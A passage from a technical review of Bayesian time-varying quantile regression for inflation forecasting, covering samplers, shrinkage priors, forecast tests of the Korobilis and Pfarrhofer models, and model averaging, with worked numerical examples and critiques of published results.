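Once the mixing variables vₜ are known, the mixture form of the asymmetric Laplace distribution turns this into a linear model with normal errors, so the sampler for one percentile can reuse the main step of the UC-SV sampler. One cycle goes as follows.

1. Draw vₜ for every quarter, taking the coefficient path and the scale σ as given.
2. Subtract θvₜ from inflation in each quarter. The result is an observation of xₜ′βₚ,ₜ with a normal error of variance κ²σvₜ.
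3. Draw the whole path of the coefficients with the Kalman filter, as the UC-SV sampler draws the trend.
4. Compute the steps βₚ,ₜ − βₚ,ₜ₋₁ from that path and draw their variances, Vₚ.
5. Draw σ, taking everything else as given.

To see how step 3 moves a percentile, suppose we model the 95th percentile with a constant as the only predictor, so that the coefficient is the level of the percentile. Suppose also that before this quarter's figure arrives the filter estimates the level at 4.0 with a variance of 0.04, that σ is 0.1, and that 1/vₜ is at its mean.

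When vₜ is 0.0475, θvₜ is −0.9. If inflation is 5.0, the adjusted observation is 5.9, with a variance of 0.2. The filter moves the level from 4.0 toward 5.9 by 0.04/(0.04 + 0.2), or one-sixth, of the gap, to 4.32. If inflation is 3.0 instead, the adjusted observation is 3.9 and the level falls only to 3.98. The upward move is 19 times the downward one because inflation should be below its 95th percentile 19 times as often as above it.

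How far inflation falls from the percentile matters much less than which side it falls on. If inflation were 8.0, the adjusted observation would be 11.6, but its variance would be 0.8, and the level would rise to 4.36, hardly further than for 5.0. In UC-SV with given volatilities, a surprise four times as large moves the trend four times as far. A single freak quarter therefore has little effect on a drifting percentile, but the percentile is also slow to follow a real surge unless the variance of its steps can rise too. Much of the difference between the published models comes from what they assume about that variance.

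### Discount factors

*Dynamic quantile linear models* (Gonçalves, Migon and Bastos, 2017; journal version 2020) presents a general version of this sampler. Its state equation is βₜ = Gₜβₜ₋₁ + ηₜ, where the matrix Gₜ can be chosen to model a trend or a seasonal pattern. The coefficients follow a random walk when Gₜ is the identity matrix.

They offered two ways to handle the variance of the steps. One is to draw it, as in step 4 above, under an inverse Wishart prior, the usual choice for a covariance matrix. The other is to fix a discount factor δ in advance. With random-walk coefficients, the filter then replaces step 4 with

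Rₜ = Cₜ₋₁ / δ

where Cₜ₋₁ is the covariance matrix of the coefficients after last quarter's data and Rₜ is the covariance matrix before this quarter's. This is the same device as λ in dynamic model averaging.

The discount factor δ sets how much weight the model gives to past data, and it can leave very few observations in the tails. If an observation from j quarters ago has δʲ times the weight of today's, a δ of 0.95 gives a total weight equal to 20 quarters, of which about one would lie below the 5th percentile. With a δ of 0.99, the total is 100 quarters and about five would lie below it. These counts are only a guide, since the vₜ also affect the weights, but they suggest that a δ suited to the median may be much too low for the tails. *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk* (2026) still uses this filter and discounting, but allows a different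 δ for each percentile.

Computing time was the other difficulty. For a simulated series of 100 observations, 5,000 rounds of the sampler took Gonçalves and colleagues about five minutes per percentile. At that speed, a forecast test with 19 percentiles and 140 forecast dates would take about nine days, and longer if the samples had more than 100 observations. They therefore developed an approximation, which treats the logarithm of vₜ as normal and updates only means and variances as each observation arrives. It ran in seconds, and its estimates were close to those of the full sampler on both the simulated series and data on British gas consumption.

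They also showed why the distribution of the steps matters, using the annual flow of the Nile at Aswan, which dropped abruptly around 1899. Between 1898 and 1899, the estimated median fell from 1,017 to 944 (in units of 100 million cubic metres) with normal steps, and from 1,047 to 890 with steps from a Student-t distribution, which has fatter tails. Normal steps of constant variance spread a sudden break over several years because they make a single large step very improbable.

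### Rewriting the model as one large regression

Korobilis, Landau and colleagues (2021), in *The time-varying evolution of inflation risks*, replaced the filter with an ordinary regression. The coefficient in any quarter is the first quarter's coefficient plus all the changes since, so the regression can estimate the first coefficient and the changes.

Take three quarters and one predictor, with values x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3. The three quantiles are

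q₁ = 2β₁

q₂ = 1β₁ + 1Δβ₂

q₃ = 3β₁ + 3Δβ₂ + 3Δβ₃

where Δβ₂ is the change between the first and second quarters and Δβ₃ the change between the second and third. In matrix form this is q = Xβ^Δ, with

| | β₁ | Δβ₂ | Δβ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Quarter 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Quarter 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each row of the matrix repeats that quarter's predictor up to the diagonal and has zeros after it. (The matrix printed in the paper has one wrong entry in its last row, as the derivation in the appendix shows.) Suppose the predictors are 2, 1 and 3. If β₁ is 0.5, Δβ₂ is 0 and Δβ₃ is 0.4, the coefficient is 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 in the three quarters, and the quantiles are 1.0, 0.5 and 2.7. The random-walk assumption is now a prior on the unknowns, under which each change is normal with mean zero.

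Each predictor's coefficient has a starting value and a change for each later quarter, so every predictor adds as many unknowns as there are observations. Four predictors and 120 quarters give 480 unknowns and 120 observations.

This is worse than an ordinary shortage of data because the coefficient path βₜ = πₜ/xₜ fits every observation perfectly, even in the three-quarter example. The check function is then zero at every percentile. Without a prior, the 5th percentile, the median and the 95th percentile would all run through every data point, and the forecast distribution would have no width. The percentiles separate only because the prior penalizes changes in the coefficients, so the prior directly affects the width of the distribution.

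Drawing 480 correlated unknowns directly requires inverting a 480 × 480 matrix, which takes on the order of 480³, or 111 million, operations. Korobilis and colleagues instead used an algorithm that Bhattacharya, Chakraborty and Mallick published in 2016. It draws a set of changes from the prior, simulates the data they would produce, and then corrects the changes in proportion to the gap between the real and simulated data. The largest matrix to invert then has one row per quarter, which reduces the work to about 120² × 480, or 6.9 million, operations.

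The filter needs far fewer operations in a model this small, since its operation count grows as T × k³ and is a small multiple of 7,680 here. The large regression needs fewer only when there are more predictors than quarters. But Korobilis and colleagues say their method is much faster than existing samplers. The gain probably comes largely from the software, because MATLAB handles one big matrix calculation faster than a loop over quarters, and they drew all 19 percentiles in the same pass. Both methods target the same posterior if the priors are the same. Pfarrhofer kept the state-space approach, with a filter inside a Gibbs sampler, and put the new ideas into the priors.

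### The horseshoe prior

The simplest prior gives each coefficient's steps a single variance, which has an inverse gamma prior. The coefficient then drifts at the same typical speed in every quarter, which suits a relationship that changes gradually. If the variance is small, the estimates spread a sudden break over several periods, as in the Nile data. A variance large enough to allow the break also lets the coefficient wander in quiet years.

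Korobilis and colleagues instead used the horseshoe prior, which gives every change its own variance:

Δβᵢ ~ N(0, λ²ψᵢ²)

λ ~ C⁺(0, 1),  ψᵢ ~ C⁺(0, 1)

C⁺(0, 1) is the half-Cauchy distribution, the positive half of a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails. The global scale λ shrinks all the changes for one percentile towards zero. Each change also has its own local scale ψᵢ, which can offset that shrinkage.

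A draw from the half-Cauchy distribution is below 1 half of the time, above 10 about 6.4% of the time and above 100 about 0.64% of the time. Suppose λ is 0.01 and there are 480 unknown changes. About half of them have a standard deviation below 0.01 and are practically zero, about 30 have one above 0.1, and about three have one above 1. The prior therefore implies long stretches with almost no change, interrupted by a few breaks of almost any size.

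The horseshoe has no settings for the researcher to choose, because the model estimates λ and the ψᵢ from the data. This is an advantage over UC-SV, in which the researcher fixes γ, and over discount factors. The prior is still not neutral, because its local scales are independent of one another, so a large change this quarter does not make a large change next quarter any more likely. That assumption is reasonable for a single event such as Britain's adoption of an inflation target in 1992, but less so for the 1970s, when the upper percentiles of inflation rose repeatedly over several years.

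### The dynamic horseshoe

In 2019 Daniel Kowal, David Matteson and David Ruppert proposed a version in which the size of the changes is itself persistent. For a single coefficient it is

Δβₜ ~ N(0, exp(hₜ))

hₜ = μ + φ(hₜ₋₁ − μ) + νₜ

where hₜ is the log variance of the change in quarter t, and νₜ has the distribution of the logarithm of a squared half-Cauchy variable. The equation resembles the one for volatility in Chan's model, but it applies to the steps of a coefficient and not to the noise in inflation, and its shocks are much more prone to extreme values.

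If φ is zero, hₜ is μ + νₜ, and the standard deviation of the change is exp(μ/2) times a half-Cauchy draw. This is the ordinary horseshoe, with exp(μ/2) in place of λ. If φ is 0.9 and the log variance is 4 above its average, the variance of this quarter's change is about 55 times normal. Without new shocks, it is still about 14 times normal a year later. Large changes therefore tend to cluster in time, as do small ones.

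Pfarrhofer set up the time-varying quantile model with inverse gamma, horseshoe and dynamic horseshoe priors. The dynamic horseshoe is the easiest to justify for inflation, since periods such as 1973–82 brought one large shift after another. But it also requires the most estimation from the data, and few observations fall beyond a tail percentile, so the percentile's path contains little information about whether its large moves cluster.

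| Prior on the steps | When coefficients move |
|---|---|
| Inverse gamma, one variance | At a similar pace in every quarter |
| Discount factor δ | In every quarter, faster when the current estimate is uncertain |
| Horseshoe | Rarely, at isolated dates, sometimes by a lot |
| Dynamic horseshoe | In clusters, with quiet periods between them |

### A drifting level for every percentile

Pfarrhofer applied these methods to inflation in their simplest form, with no predictors except a constant:

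πₜ = τₚ,ₜ + εₚ,ₜ

τₚ,ₜ = τₚ,ₜ₋₁ + ηₚ,ₜ

Pfarrhofer's unobserved component quantile regression is the quantile counterpart of UC-SV. UC-SV has a single trend, and the volatilities determine how far the percentiles lie on either side of it. In Pfarrhofer's model, every percentile has its own drifting level τₚ,ₜ. The distribution can therefore become skewed to the right without any predictors, for example if the 95th percentile rises while the 5th percentile and the median stay where they are.

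τₚ,ₜ is roughly a percentile of recent inflation, where the data and the prior on the steps together determine how far back "recent" goes. A 95th percentile based on a fixed window of 40 quarters would change abruptly whenever a quarter of high inflation dropped out of the window, whereas τₚ,ₜ changes by smaller amounts.

The model updates unevenly, as in the numerical example above. If the filter's variance stays at 0.04, one quarter of inflation a point above the 95th percentile raises the level by about 0.32 points, and it then takes 19 quarters of inflation a point below the level to bring it back. After a surge, the upper percentiles may therefore stay high for years, much longer than the median, and the distribution stays skewed to the right. Forecasters might want this persistence after a decade like the 1970s, because the risk of high inflation may remain. After a short surge, it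 would make the upper tail too long. Similarly, the 5th percentile may stay low for years after a deflation scare.

The intercept-only form also makes the shortage of data less severe. Each percentile has one unknown level per quarter, so the number of unknowns equals the number of observations instead of being a multiple of it, and there are no slopes to estimate from a handful of tail observations. The perfect-fit problem remains, so the prior on the steps still matters. However, the model responds only to inflation itself, so a jump in energy prices or a credit crunch changes the forecast distribution only after it has shown up in the inflation figures.

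### A scale that changes over time

In the models so far, each percentile has one scale parameter σ for the whole sample. Gonçalves and colleagues suggested letting the logarithm of σ follow a random walk, and Pfarrhofer built a scale that changes over time into the general model.

The scale σ affects the quantile, xₜ′βₚ,ₜ, only indirectly, through the variance of the adjusted observation, κ²σvₜ. In the numerical example, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the level's rise after inflation of 5.0 from 0.32 to 0.17 points. The percentiles therefore become less responsive to new data when the scale rises in turbulent years and more responsive when it falls in calm years.

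Giving volatile data less weight may or may not be what a forecaster wants. It makes sense in a mean regression, where volatile data are noisy measurements of the trend, but a burst of volatility should move a tail percentile. On the other hand, a constant σ fitted to the 1970s and 1990s together will be too small for the 1970s, making the percentile path too jumpy, and too large for the 1990s, making it too sluggish.

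Korobilis and colleagues tried letting the scale change over time for euro-area inflation, but dropped the idea because it consistently worsened the fit and the forecasts. They attributed the poor results to their short sample, noting that others had used a changing scale on much longer series of financial returns. Even when the scale is constant over time, each percentile has its own, so the distribution can still take complicated shapes.

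### Forecasting several quarters ahead

The natural way to forecast with a state-space model is to continue the random walk. For each draw the sampler has kept, the computer adds random steps to the latest coefficients until it reaches the forecast quarter. Gonçalves and colleagues used this method to forecast the median annual incidence of tuberculosis in Rio de Janeiro twenty years ahead from 15 annual observations. The band around their forecast describes uncertainty about the median, so it is narrower than a range for the number of cases would be.

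That distinction determines whether the forecast distribution widens with the horizon. Pfarrhofer's forecast of each quantile is the mean of that quantile's predictive distribution. If the level is a random walk, its future steps average zero, so the mean is the same three years ahead as one quarter ahead. Uncertainty about each quantile grows with the horizon, but the quantile forecasts do not change, so the forecast distribution does not widen.

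A forecast distribution built from these averages is too narrow at long horizons if the levels do drift. Suppose inflation is normal around a known trend with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the trend's quarterly steps have a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the UC-SV example. All the percentiles then move with the trend, and the average forecast of the 95th percentile is 1.645 points above today's trend at every horizon. Inflation exceeds that value 5.8% of the time one quarter ahead, close to the intended 5%. Twelve quarters ahead, it does so 12.7% of the time, and the correct 95th percentile is 2.37 points above today's trend.

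Pooling the simulated futures, as forecasters do with UC-SV, would restore the missing width. Pooling is awkward here because the sampler treats each percentile separately. Forecasters would have to turn the 19 simulated percentiles in each draw into a distribution, and because the percentiles' future steps are independent, in many draws a lower percentile would end up above a higher one.

Korobilis and colleagues used the direct method instead, with a separate regression for each horizon h and each percentile:

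πₜ₊ₕ = cₜ + φ₁,ₜπₜ + φ₂,ₜπₜ₋₁ + bₜzₜ + εₜ₊ₕ

where zₜ is an outside predictor such as loan growth, and cₜ, φ₁,ₜ, φ₂,ₜ and bₜ all follow random walks. Here the width can grow with the horizon. Current inflation says a lot about next quarter and much less about inflation in three years' time, so the fitted percentiles lie further apart in the twelve-quarter regression. This depends on what happened in the sample, and no part of the model guarantees it. The forecast also applies the latest estimated coefficients unchanged, which leaves out any drift between now and the forecast date.

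The direct method doesn't help the model with only a drifting level, because it gives the same forecast at every horizon. Without lags or predictors, the regression for twelve quarters ahead uses the same inflation series as the regression for one quarter ahead, with the dates relabelled, so it produces the same path for the level. Whichever method the forecaster uses, any intercept-only quantile model that reports the average level has a forecast distribution of the same width at every horizon, which risks being too wide at short horizons, too narrow at long ones, or both.

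### A test on artificial data

Korobilis and colleagues tested whether their sampler recovers coefficients that change over time by simulating 500 datasets of 200 observations for each of eight error distributions. Each dataset has two random predictors, whose coefficients drift slowly around a long-run mean drawn between −2 and 2. The first coefficient, however, drops to zero after a third of the sample, to imitate a predictor that is useful only for a while.

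They fitted a drifting regression for the mean, with normal errors and stochastic volatility, and drifting quantile regressions at seven percentiles from the 5th to the 95th. Both kinds of model used the horseshoe prior and the same sampler, so they differ mainly in the error distribution. The table gives the mean squared difference between the true and estimated coefficients. The printed formula omits the square, presumably by mistake. The variances follow from the error distributions the paper specifies.

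| Error distribution | Variance of the errors | Mean model | Quantile models (range over seven percentiles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.04–0.06 |
| Skewed | 1.03 | 0.25 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Sharp peak, fat tails | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Mostly tiny, some large | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Two peaks | 1.44 | 0.10 | 0.06–0.09 |
| Two peaks, far apart | 2.50 | 0.21 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Two peaks, skewed | 1.20 | 0.45 | 0.03–0.05 |
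| Three peaks | 1.63 | 1.03 | 0.06–0.09 |

The mean model clearly wins when the errors are normal, as it should, and does about as well as the quantile models in the two fat-tailed cases. The quantile models have a clear advantage when the errors are skewed or have several peaks, and the mean model loses badly when there are three. Korobilis and colleagues conclude that the quantile model will do better on inflation, because inflation is not normally distributed. That conclusion is broader than the table supports, since fat tails are a common way for economic data to depart from normality.

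The size of that advantage is also hard to explain. If the volatilities and step sizes are known, a normal model's estimate of the coefficients is a weighted sum of the observations, and its mean squared error depends on the variance of the errors but not on their shape. Three-peaked errors with a variance of 1.63 should then raise the mean squared error by a factor of at most 1.63, but the table shows a factor of about 100. Skewed errors with almost the same variance as the normal ones raise it by a factor of 25. The volatilities and step sizes are unknown, which weakens this argument, but probably not enough to explain such large increases.

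Under this design, setting both coefficients to zero in every period would give a mean squared error of about 1 on average, so with three-peaked errors the mean model did no better than an estimate that uses no data. That looks more like a failure of the estimation, perhaps in the stochastic volatility or the shrinkage, than the usual effect of assuming the wrong error distribution. A mean model that worked properly would probably still be less accurate than the quantile models in some of these cases, but the gap would be much smaller.

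The simulated errors are also independent of the predictors, so the true slopes are the same at every percentile in all 4,000 artificial datasets. Quantile regression is most useful when the slopes differ, for example when a credit spread shifts the 10th percentile but not the 90th.

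## Forecast tests of time-varying quantile models, 2021–2026

The simulations by Korobilis and colleagues could not show whether separate drifting quantiles improve forecasts of actual inflation. Korobilis and colleagues tested this in a 2021 paper by forecasting core inflation in the euro area, and Pfarrhofer tested it the same year by forecasting consumer price inflation in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area. Other researchers have combined several quantile models instead of choosing one.

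### Core inflation in the euro area

Korobilis and colleagues used quarterly data from 1990 to 2019 to forecast the annualised core inflation rate for the quarter four or twelve quarters ahead. They estimated each model on the first half of the sample and made a forecast, then repeated this, adding one quarter of data each time. This gives at most about 60 outcomes to score, and about three of those 60 should fall below a correct 5th percentile.

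The benchmark is an AR(2), which regresses future inflation on its two latest quarterly rates, with constant coefficients and a constant error variance. The other 160 models are tested against it. Eight have no financial indicator, and the remaining 152 are eight types of model, each run with one of 19 indicators. Some models forecast the mean and have changing volatility, while others forecast each percentile separately. Some include only past inflation, and others are Phillips curves with expected inflation, the output gap and relative import prices. All but the benchmark use the horseshoe prior.

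The conference draft of June 2021 misprints the quantile score as

(π − q) × 1{π ≤ q}

which leaves out the quantile level p. As printed, the score is zero when inflation exceeds the forecast and negative otherwise, so a forecaster could improve it without limit by raising q. With a 95th-percentile forecast of 4.0 and inflation of 3.0, it gives −1, while the correct formula gives 0.05. This is almost certainly a typing slip, because the draft calls the score a loss and a loss that is never positive makes little sense. The published ratios can't confirm it, though, since two negative averages also have a positive ratio.

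The table shows each model's average quantile score divided by the AR(2)'s, so a number below 1 is an improvement. The last two rows are averages over the 19 indicators.

| Quantile score relative to an AR(2) | 5th percentile, 4 quarters | 95th percentile, 4 quarters | 5th percentile, 12 quarters | 95th percentile, 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile autoregression, drifting | 0.988 | 0.839 | 1.144 | 0.852 |
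| Quantile model, drifting level only | 1.025 | 0.853 | 1.235 | 0.826 |
| Mean autoregression, drifting, changing volatility | 1.496 | 0.896 | 2.423 | 0.752 |
| Mean model, drifting level, changing volatility | 1.654 | 0.914 | 2.412 | 0.691 |
| Quantile Phillips curve, fixed | 2.383 | 1.543 | 3.356 | 0.782 |
| Quantile Phillips curve, drifting | 1.129 | 0.926 | 3.652 | 0.959 |
| Quantile autoregression with one indicator, fixed | 1.440 | 0.921 | 2.161 | 0.892 |
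| Quantile autoregression with one indicator, drifting | 1.023 | 0.843 | 1.163 | 0.895 |

Four quarters ahead, the drifting quantile autoregression improved on the AR(2) benchmark by 16% at the 95th percentile and by 1% at the 5th. The 1% gain is weak evidence of an improvement, because the same model scored 24% worse than the benchmark at the 10th percentile. None of the paper's 16 groups of models beat the AR(2) at the 10th percentile four or twelve quarters ahead, or at the 5th percentile twelve quarters ahead.

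Luck probably helped the benchmark in the lower tail. Core inflation averaged 2.1% from 1990 to mid-2007, with a standard deviation of 1.0. From then until 2019, it averaged 1.1% with a standard deviation of 0.4, and its 5th and 95th percentiles were 0.50% and 1.84%. A normal distribution forecast in 2007 using the earlier mean and standard deviation would have had a 5th percentile of 0.46%, which is almost exactly right. Its centre would have been a point too high and its spread far too wide, but these errors would have cancelled in the lower tail. In the upper tail they would have added up, giving a 95th percentile of about 3.7%, nearly two points too high.

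If later inflation was roughly normal, even a perfect forecast would have a relative score of 1.00 against that forecaster at the 5th percentile, compared with 0.31 at the 95th. The AR(2) is a better forecaster because it responds to recent inflation. But its forecasts also return towards the sample average, especially at twelve quarters, so its errors probably cancelled in a similar way. A good forecast may therefore have a relative score near 1 in the lower tail, but not one as high as 2.4. The two drifting mean models in the table have scores that high three years ahead.

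### What drift and separate quantiles each added

The test does not include a fixed-coefficient quantile autoregression without an indicator, so the last two rows of the table give the cleanest measure of what letting the coefficients drift adds. Drift cut the average score at the 5th percentile by 29% at four quarters and by 46% at twelve. At the 95th percentile, it cut the score by 8% at four quarters and made no difference at twelve. Most of the benefit was in the lower tail, where fixed coefficients had done very badly.

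In the quantile Phillips curve, letting the coefficients drift halved the lower-tail score (lower is better) at four quarters but raised both tail scores at twelve. At that longer horizon, the direct method's newest coefficients are already three years old, and the Phillips curve has more coefficients that can become inaccurate in that time.

Modelling quantiles separately also helped mainly in the lower tail. At the 5th percentile, the drifting quantile autoregression had a much lower score than the drifting mean autoregression at both horizons. At the 95th percentile, it was slightly better at four quarters and clearly worse at twelve. Among models without an indicator, the best for high inflation three years ahead was a mean model with a drifting level and changing volatility, which scored 0.691. It resembles UC-SV but has no stochastic volatility in the trend's steps.

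Korobilis and colleagues also compared the density that each forecast gave to the outcome, relative to the AR(2). Higher values are better. The same simple mean model scored highest at four quarters, with 1.314, just ahead of the drifting quantile Phillips curve at 1.308. At twelve quarters, the drifting quantile autoregression scored highest, with 1.245, compared with 1.210 for the simple mean model. With 60 overlapping forecasts, these gaps are too small to show which model forecasts better.

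### Money, credit and the choice of winners

The 19 indicators cover money, credit, interest rate spreads, share prices, house prices and an index of financial stress. On average, adding an indicator slightly worsened the drifting quantile autoregression's score at both horizons and in both tails. Korobilis and colleagues therefore turned to the individual indicators that did best.

| Forecast | Best indicator | Type of model | Score | Average score for that type |
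|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile, 4 quarters | Loans to the private sector | Drifting mean Phillips curve | 0.891 | 0.973 |
| 95th percentile, 4 quarters | Loans to firms | Drifting mean Phillips curve | 0.761 | 0.963 |
| 5th percentile, 12 quarters | Private-sector loans relative to GDP | Drifting quantile autoregression | 0.951 | 1.163 |
| 95th percentile, 12 quarters | Loans to households | Drifting quantile Phillips curve | 0.635 | 0.922 |

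The appendix lists a different best model for the second row, a mean autoregression with fixed coefficients and total credit, with the same score of 0.761, so one of the two entries must be wrong. The drifting quantile autoregression with loans to the private sector came next at 0.767. The same model with the narrow money stock M1 relative to GDP gave the best overall density forecast four quarters ahead.

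Korobilis and colleagues give economic reasons for these results. The coefficients on credit growth tend to be positive, which they read as a sign of how tight finance is for firms and households. The coefficient on M1 relative to GDP tends to be negative, perhaps because people hold more cash when they are uncertain and put off spending. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the ranking, and it would have been easy to find similar explanations for other top-ranked predictors.

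The best models' advantage also comes from a few episodes. At the 5th percentile, the drifting quantile autoregression without M1 relative to GDP made its large extra errors mainly in 2008 and 2009. The version with this indicator but fixed coefficients also made large errors in 2013, 2016 and 2017. At the 95th percentile, the model without private-sector loans did worse from 2007 to 2009, in mid-2011 and in late 2014.

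Picking the model with the best score out of many exaggerates its accuracy. If 19 models are equally accurate and their scores differ only by independent chance, the best score will on average be about 1.84 standard deviations below the mean. For the drifting quantile autoregression at the 95th percentile four quarters ahead, the average score with an indicator is 0.843 and the best is 0.767. Chance differences with a standard deviation of 0.04 would produce that gap, and a few tail outcomes can easily move a score by that much.

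The result for loans to households is harder to dismiss, because chance differences would need a standard deviation of about 0.16 to explain it. The same model also came first at the 90th percentile and on overall density twelve quarters ahead, but this adds limited support because the same outcomes determine all three measures. There are about 50 outcomes, and because the twelve-quarter forecasts overlap, they provide about as much information on the average error as four independent forecasts.

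Two other results suggest caution. The ranking covers only models with an indicator, but the simple mean model with a drifting level, at 0.691, would have come third at the 95th percentile twelve quarters ahead, just behind a quantile autoregression with the ratio of private-sector credit to GDP. At the 10th percentile twelve quarters ahead, only two of the 160 models beat the AR(2). These were mean regressions with fixed coefficients, using house prices and M1, and neither was among the top three at the 5th percentile. If loans really helped to forecast low inflation, they should have helped at both the 5th and 10th percentiles.

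A fairer test would choose the indicator at each date using only past scores and then score that choice on the next outcome, as Carriero and colleagues did with their ridge penalty. Korobilis and colleagues tested one indicator at a time to see what information each contained, and they acknowledge that combining predictors or forecasts is a reliable way to improve accuracy. Their euro area evidence favors drifting quantile models over fixed ones more strongly than it favors any particular indicator.

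### Against UC-SV in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area

Pfarrhofer used a harder benchmark, UC-SV, and compared it with a quantile model at horizons of one, four and twelve quarters. The quantile model has no predictors, only a drifting level for each percentile. The US forecasts cover about sixty years, including the 1970s, the Volcker disinflation and the long calm that followed. The euro-area test, on core inflation, covers about fifteen mostly quiet years.

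For the United States, the version with a changing scale had a CRPS about 9 to 17% worse than UC-SV's one quarter ahead and about 5 to 7% better twelve quarters ahead. Its log scores were worse. Pfarrhofer concluded that the quantile model was competitive overall and did particularly well at longer horizons and in the tails, and that its forecast distributions were sometimes skewed and occasionally had heavy tails.

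The quantile model forecasts less accurately than UC-SV one quarter ahead, which is consistent with how it updates, since a large surprise moves its percentiles only slightly more than a small one. UC-SV can adjust its trend by most of a surprise, as it did in the 1970s, and this fast adjustment matters most for forecasts of the next quarter.

The gain at twelve quarters is more surprising, because a model with only drifting levels has a forecast distribution of the same width at every horizon, which should make its forecasts worse three years ahead. But the UC-SV distribution may widen too much with the horizon. In the earlier numerical example, its standard deviation rose from 1.21 points at one quarter to 2.40 at twelve, mostly because the model assumes that volatility follows a random walk.

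As a rough illustration, suppose that inflation three years ahead has a standard deviation of 1 three-quarters of the time and 3 in the remaining quarter. Two normal forecasts are both centred correctly, one with a standard deviation of 1.21 and the other with 2.40. The narrow forecast has the better average CRPS, 0.90 against 0.97 (a ratio of 0.93), but the wide one has the better average log score, −2.05 against −2.13.

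This is the same pattern as in the US results. A distribution that doesn't widen can beat UC-SV on CRPS and lose on the log score, because it gains on CRPS in calm years and loses heavily on the log score in turbulent ones. The example overstates how much UC-SV's width worsens its score, since its real distribution has fat tails and a narrower middle than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. Still, the gain at twelve quarters may be due more to the random walk in UC-SV's volatility than to modelling quantiles separately. The natural way to check would be to compare against a version of UC-SV whose volatility returns to an average level, as in Chan's model.

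The way researchers compute the two scores may also contribute. Pfarrhofer's CRPS stops at the 5th and 95th percentiles, but in a quarter of extreme inflation the log score depends on the assumption used to fill in the tails beyond them, and that assumption can greatly worsen the quantile model's score.

Sixty years of US forecasts at a twelve-quarter horizon measure average error about as precisely as twenty independent forecasts would, so an advantage of 5 to 7% is modest evidence. The euro-area forecasts cover about eighteen years, equivalent to about six independent forecasts. That is enough to identify a bad model at that horizon but hardly enough to rank two reasonable ones.

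The two studies agree fairly well where they overlap. In the euro-area core inflation test, the quantile model with only a drifting level is similar to Pfarrhofer's, and the mean model with a drifting level and changing volatility is similar to UC-SV. On overall density, the quantile model was behind the mean model at four quarters (1.260 against 1.314) and slightly ahead at twelve (1.234 against 1.210). Although the studies used different data and scores, the quantile model gained on its rival in both as the horizon lengthened.

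The unadjusted forecasts are the better basis for comparing the priors in Pfarrhofer's 2021 preprint, because the labels appear to be swapped in some rows for forecasts adjusted so that the percentiles cannot cross. In those rows, the numbers under the dynamic horseshoe prior match the unadjusted numbers for the inverse gamma prior, and vice versa. The two priors make opposite assumptions about when percentiles move, so relying on the printed labels could reverse a conclusion about which assumption suits inflation. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Economic Dynamics and Control* in 2022.

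### Whether a changing scale helps

Pfarrhofer's model includes a changing scale, which Korobilis and colleagues found consistently made their own forecasts worse. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the US ratios compare a whole quantile model with UC-SV and so do not measure what the changing scale contributed. Korobilis and colleagues isolated its effect by comparing their model with and without it, but only for one short series.

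They blamed the length of that series. In the asymmetric Laplace model, each quarter's quantile score has an exponential distribution with mean σ, so its standard deviation is also σ. An average over 20 quarters therefore estimates σ with a standard error of 22% of σ. The euro-area models started with about 60 quarters, which is enough to detect a large change in scale but not to track the scale closely over time.

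The type of inflation probably mattered too. A lower scale makes a percentile respond more to each new observation. Core inflation in the euro area became much less volatile after 2007 and stayed close to 1%, so a changing scale would have fallen and made the percentiles more volatile when there was little movement worth following. US consumer price inflation has varied far more, over a much longer period, so a changing scale is more useful there.

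If this is right, a changing scale should help on long headline series with several regime changes and hurt on short core series. This explanation is a guess, because no test here varies sample length and price index separately.

### Averaging dynamic quantile models

Forecasters who are unsure which predictors to use can average over many models. Koop and Korobilis did this for the mean with one pass of the Kalman filter per model. One pass isn't enough for quantile models, because the mixing variables have to be simulated, and 14 predictors give 16,384 combinations. Bernardi and colleagues reduced the computation by running many simulations in parallel and updating them each quarter instead of starting again. When a new inflation figure arrives, each simulation draws the mixing variable and the coefficients for that quarter, then runs a few full cycles to adjust its earlier draws to the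 new data. To save time, it can revise only the coefficients of the most recent quarters.

The weights on the models follow the same two steps as in dynamic model averaging, with the same forgetting factor α, except that the density each model gives to the outcome now comes from the asymmetric Laplace distribution. If we ignore uncertainty about the parameters, each model's weight changes in proportion to

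exp(−QSₚ/σ)/σ

so a model gains weight when its quantile score is lower than its rivals'. This is a sensible criterion, since it is the one by which forecasters judge quantiles. It also means that a few quarters decide the weights in the tails.

Suppose two models start with equal weights and forecast the 95th percentile at 4.0 and 5.0, and σ is 0.1 for both. If inflation is 3.0, their scores are 0.05 and 0.10, and the odds move towards the lower forecast by a factor of 1.65. If inflation is 6.0, the scores are 1.90 and 0.95, and the odds move towards the higher forecast by a factor of about 13,000. If α were 1, it would take 19 quarters with inflation at 3.0 to reverse that shift.

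With the forgetting factor α at 0.95, evidence from a quarter with inflation above the 95th percentile keeps only 36% of its influence after 20 quarters, the average wait for the next such quarter. A value of α that works well for the median may therefore leave the weights in the tail dependent on one or two events. Using a different α for each percentile would help, but there would be more settings to choose.

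Averaging quantiles also differs from averaging distributions. Suppose two equally weighted models forecast normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, one centred on 2% and the other on 5%. The average of their 95th percentiles is 5.1%. If we instead average the two distributions, as Koop and Korobilis did, the 95th percentile is 6.3%. Averaging each percentile gives a distribution centred on 3.5% that is no wider than either model's, so the forecast does not reflect their disagreement, which is a drawback in the periods when models disagree most.

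For US inflation, the weights were more detailed than the coefficients described earlier. Money growth and the interest rate spread mattered only at the lower and upper quartiles. Employment and share prices became useful for the median after the mid-1980s, and the Treasury bill rate stopped being useful at the end of the 1970s. Investment, GDP, and indexes of manufacturers' purchasing and suppliers' deliveries never had a weight above one half at any percentile.

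On average, the models included more predictors at the 75th percentile than at the 25th. Bernardi and colleagues take this to mean that high inflation has more causes than low inflation. It could also be that good predictors are harder to distinguish from useless ones with the data at the upper percentile, so the method keeps more of both.

### Synthesis of four quantile models

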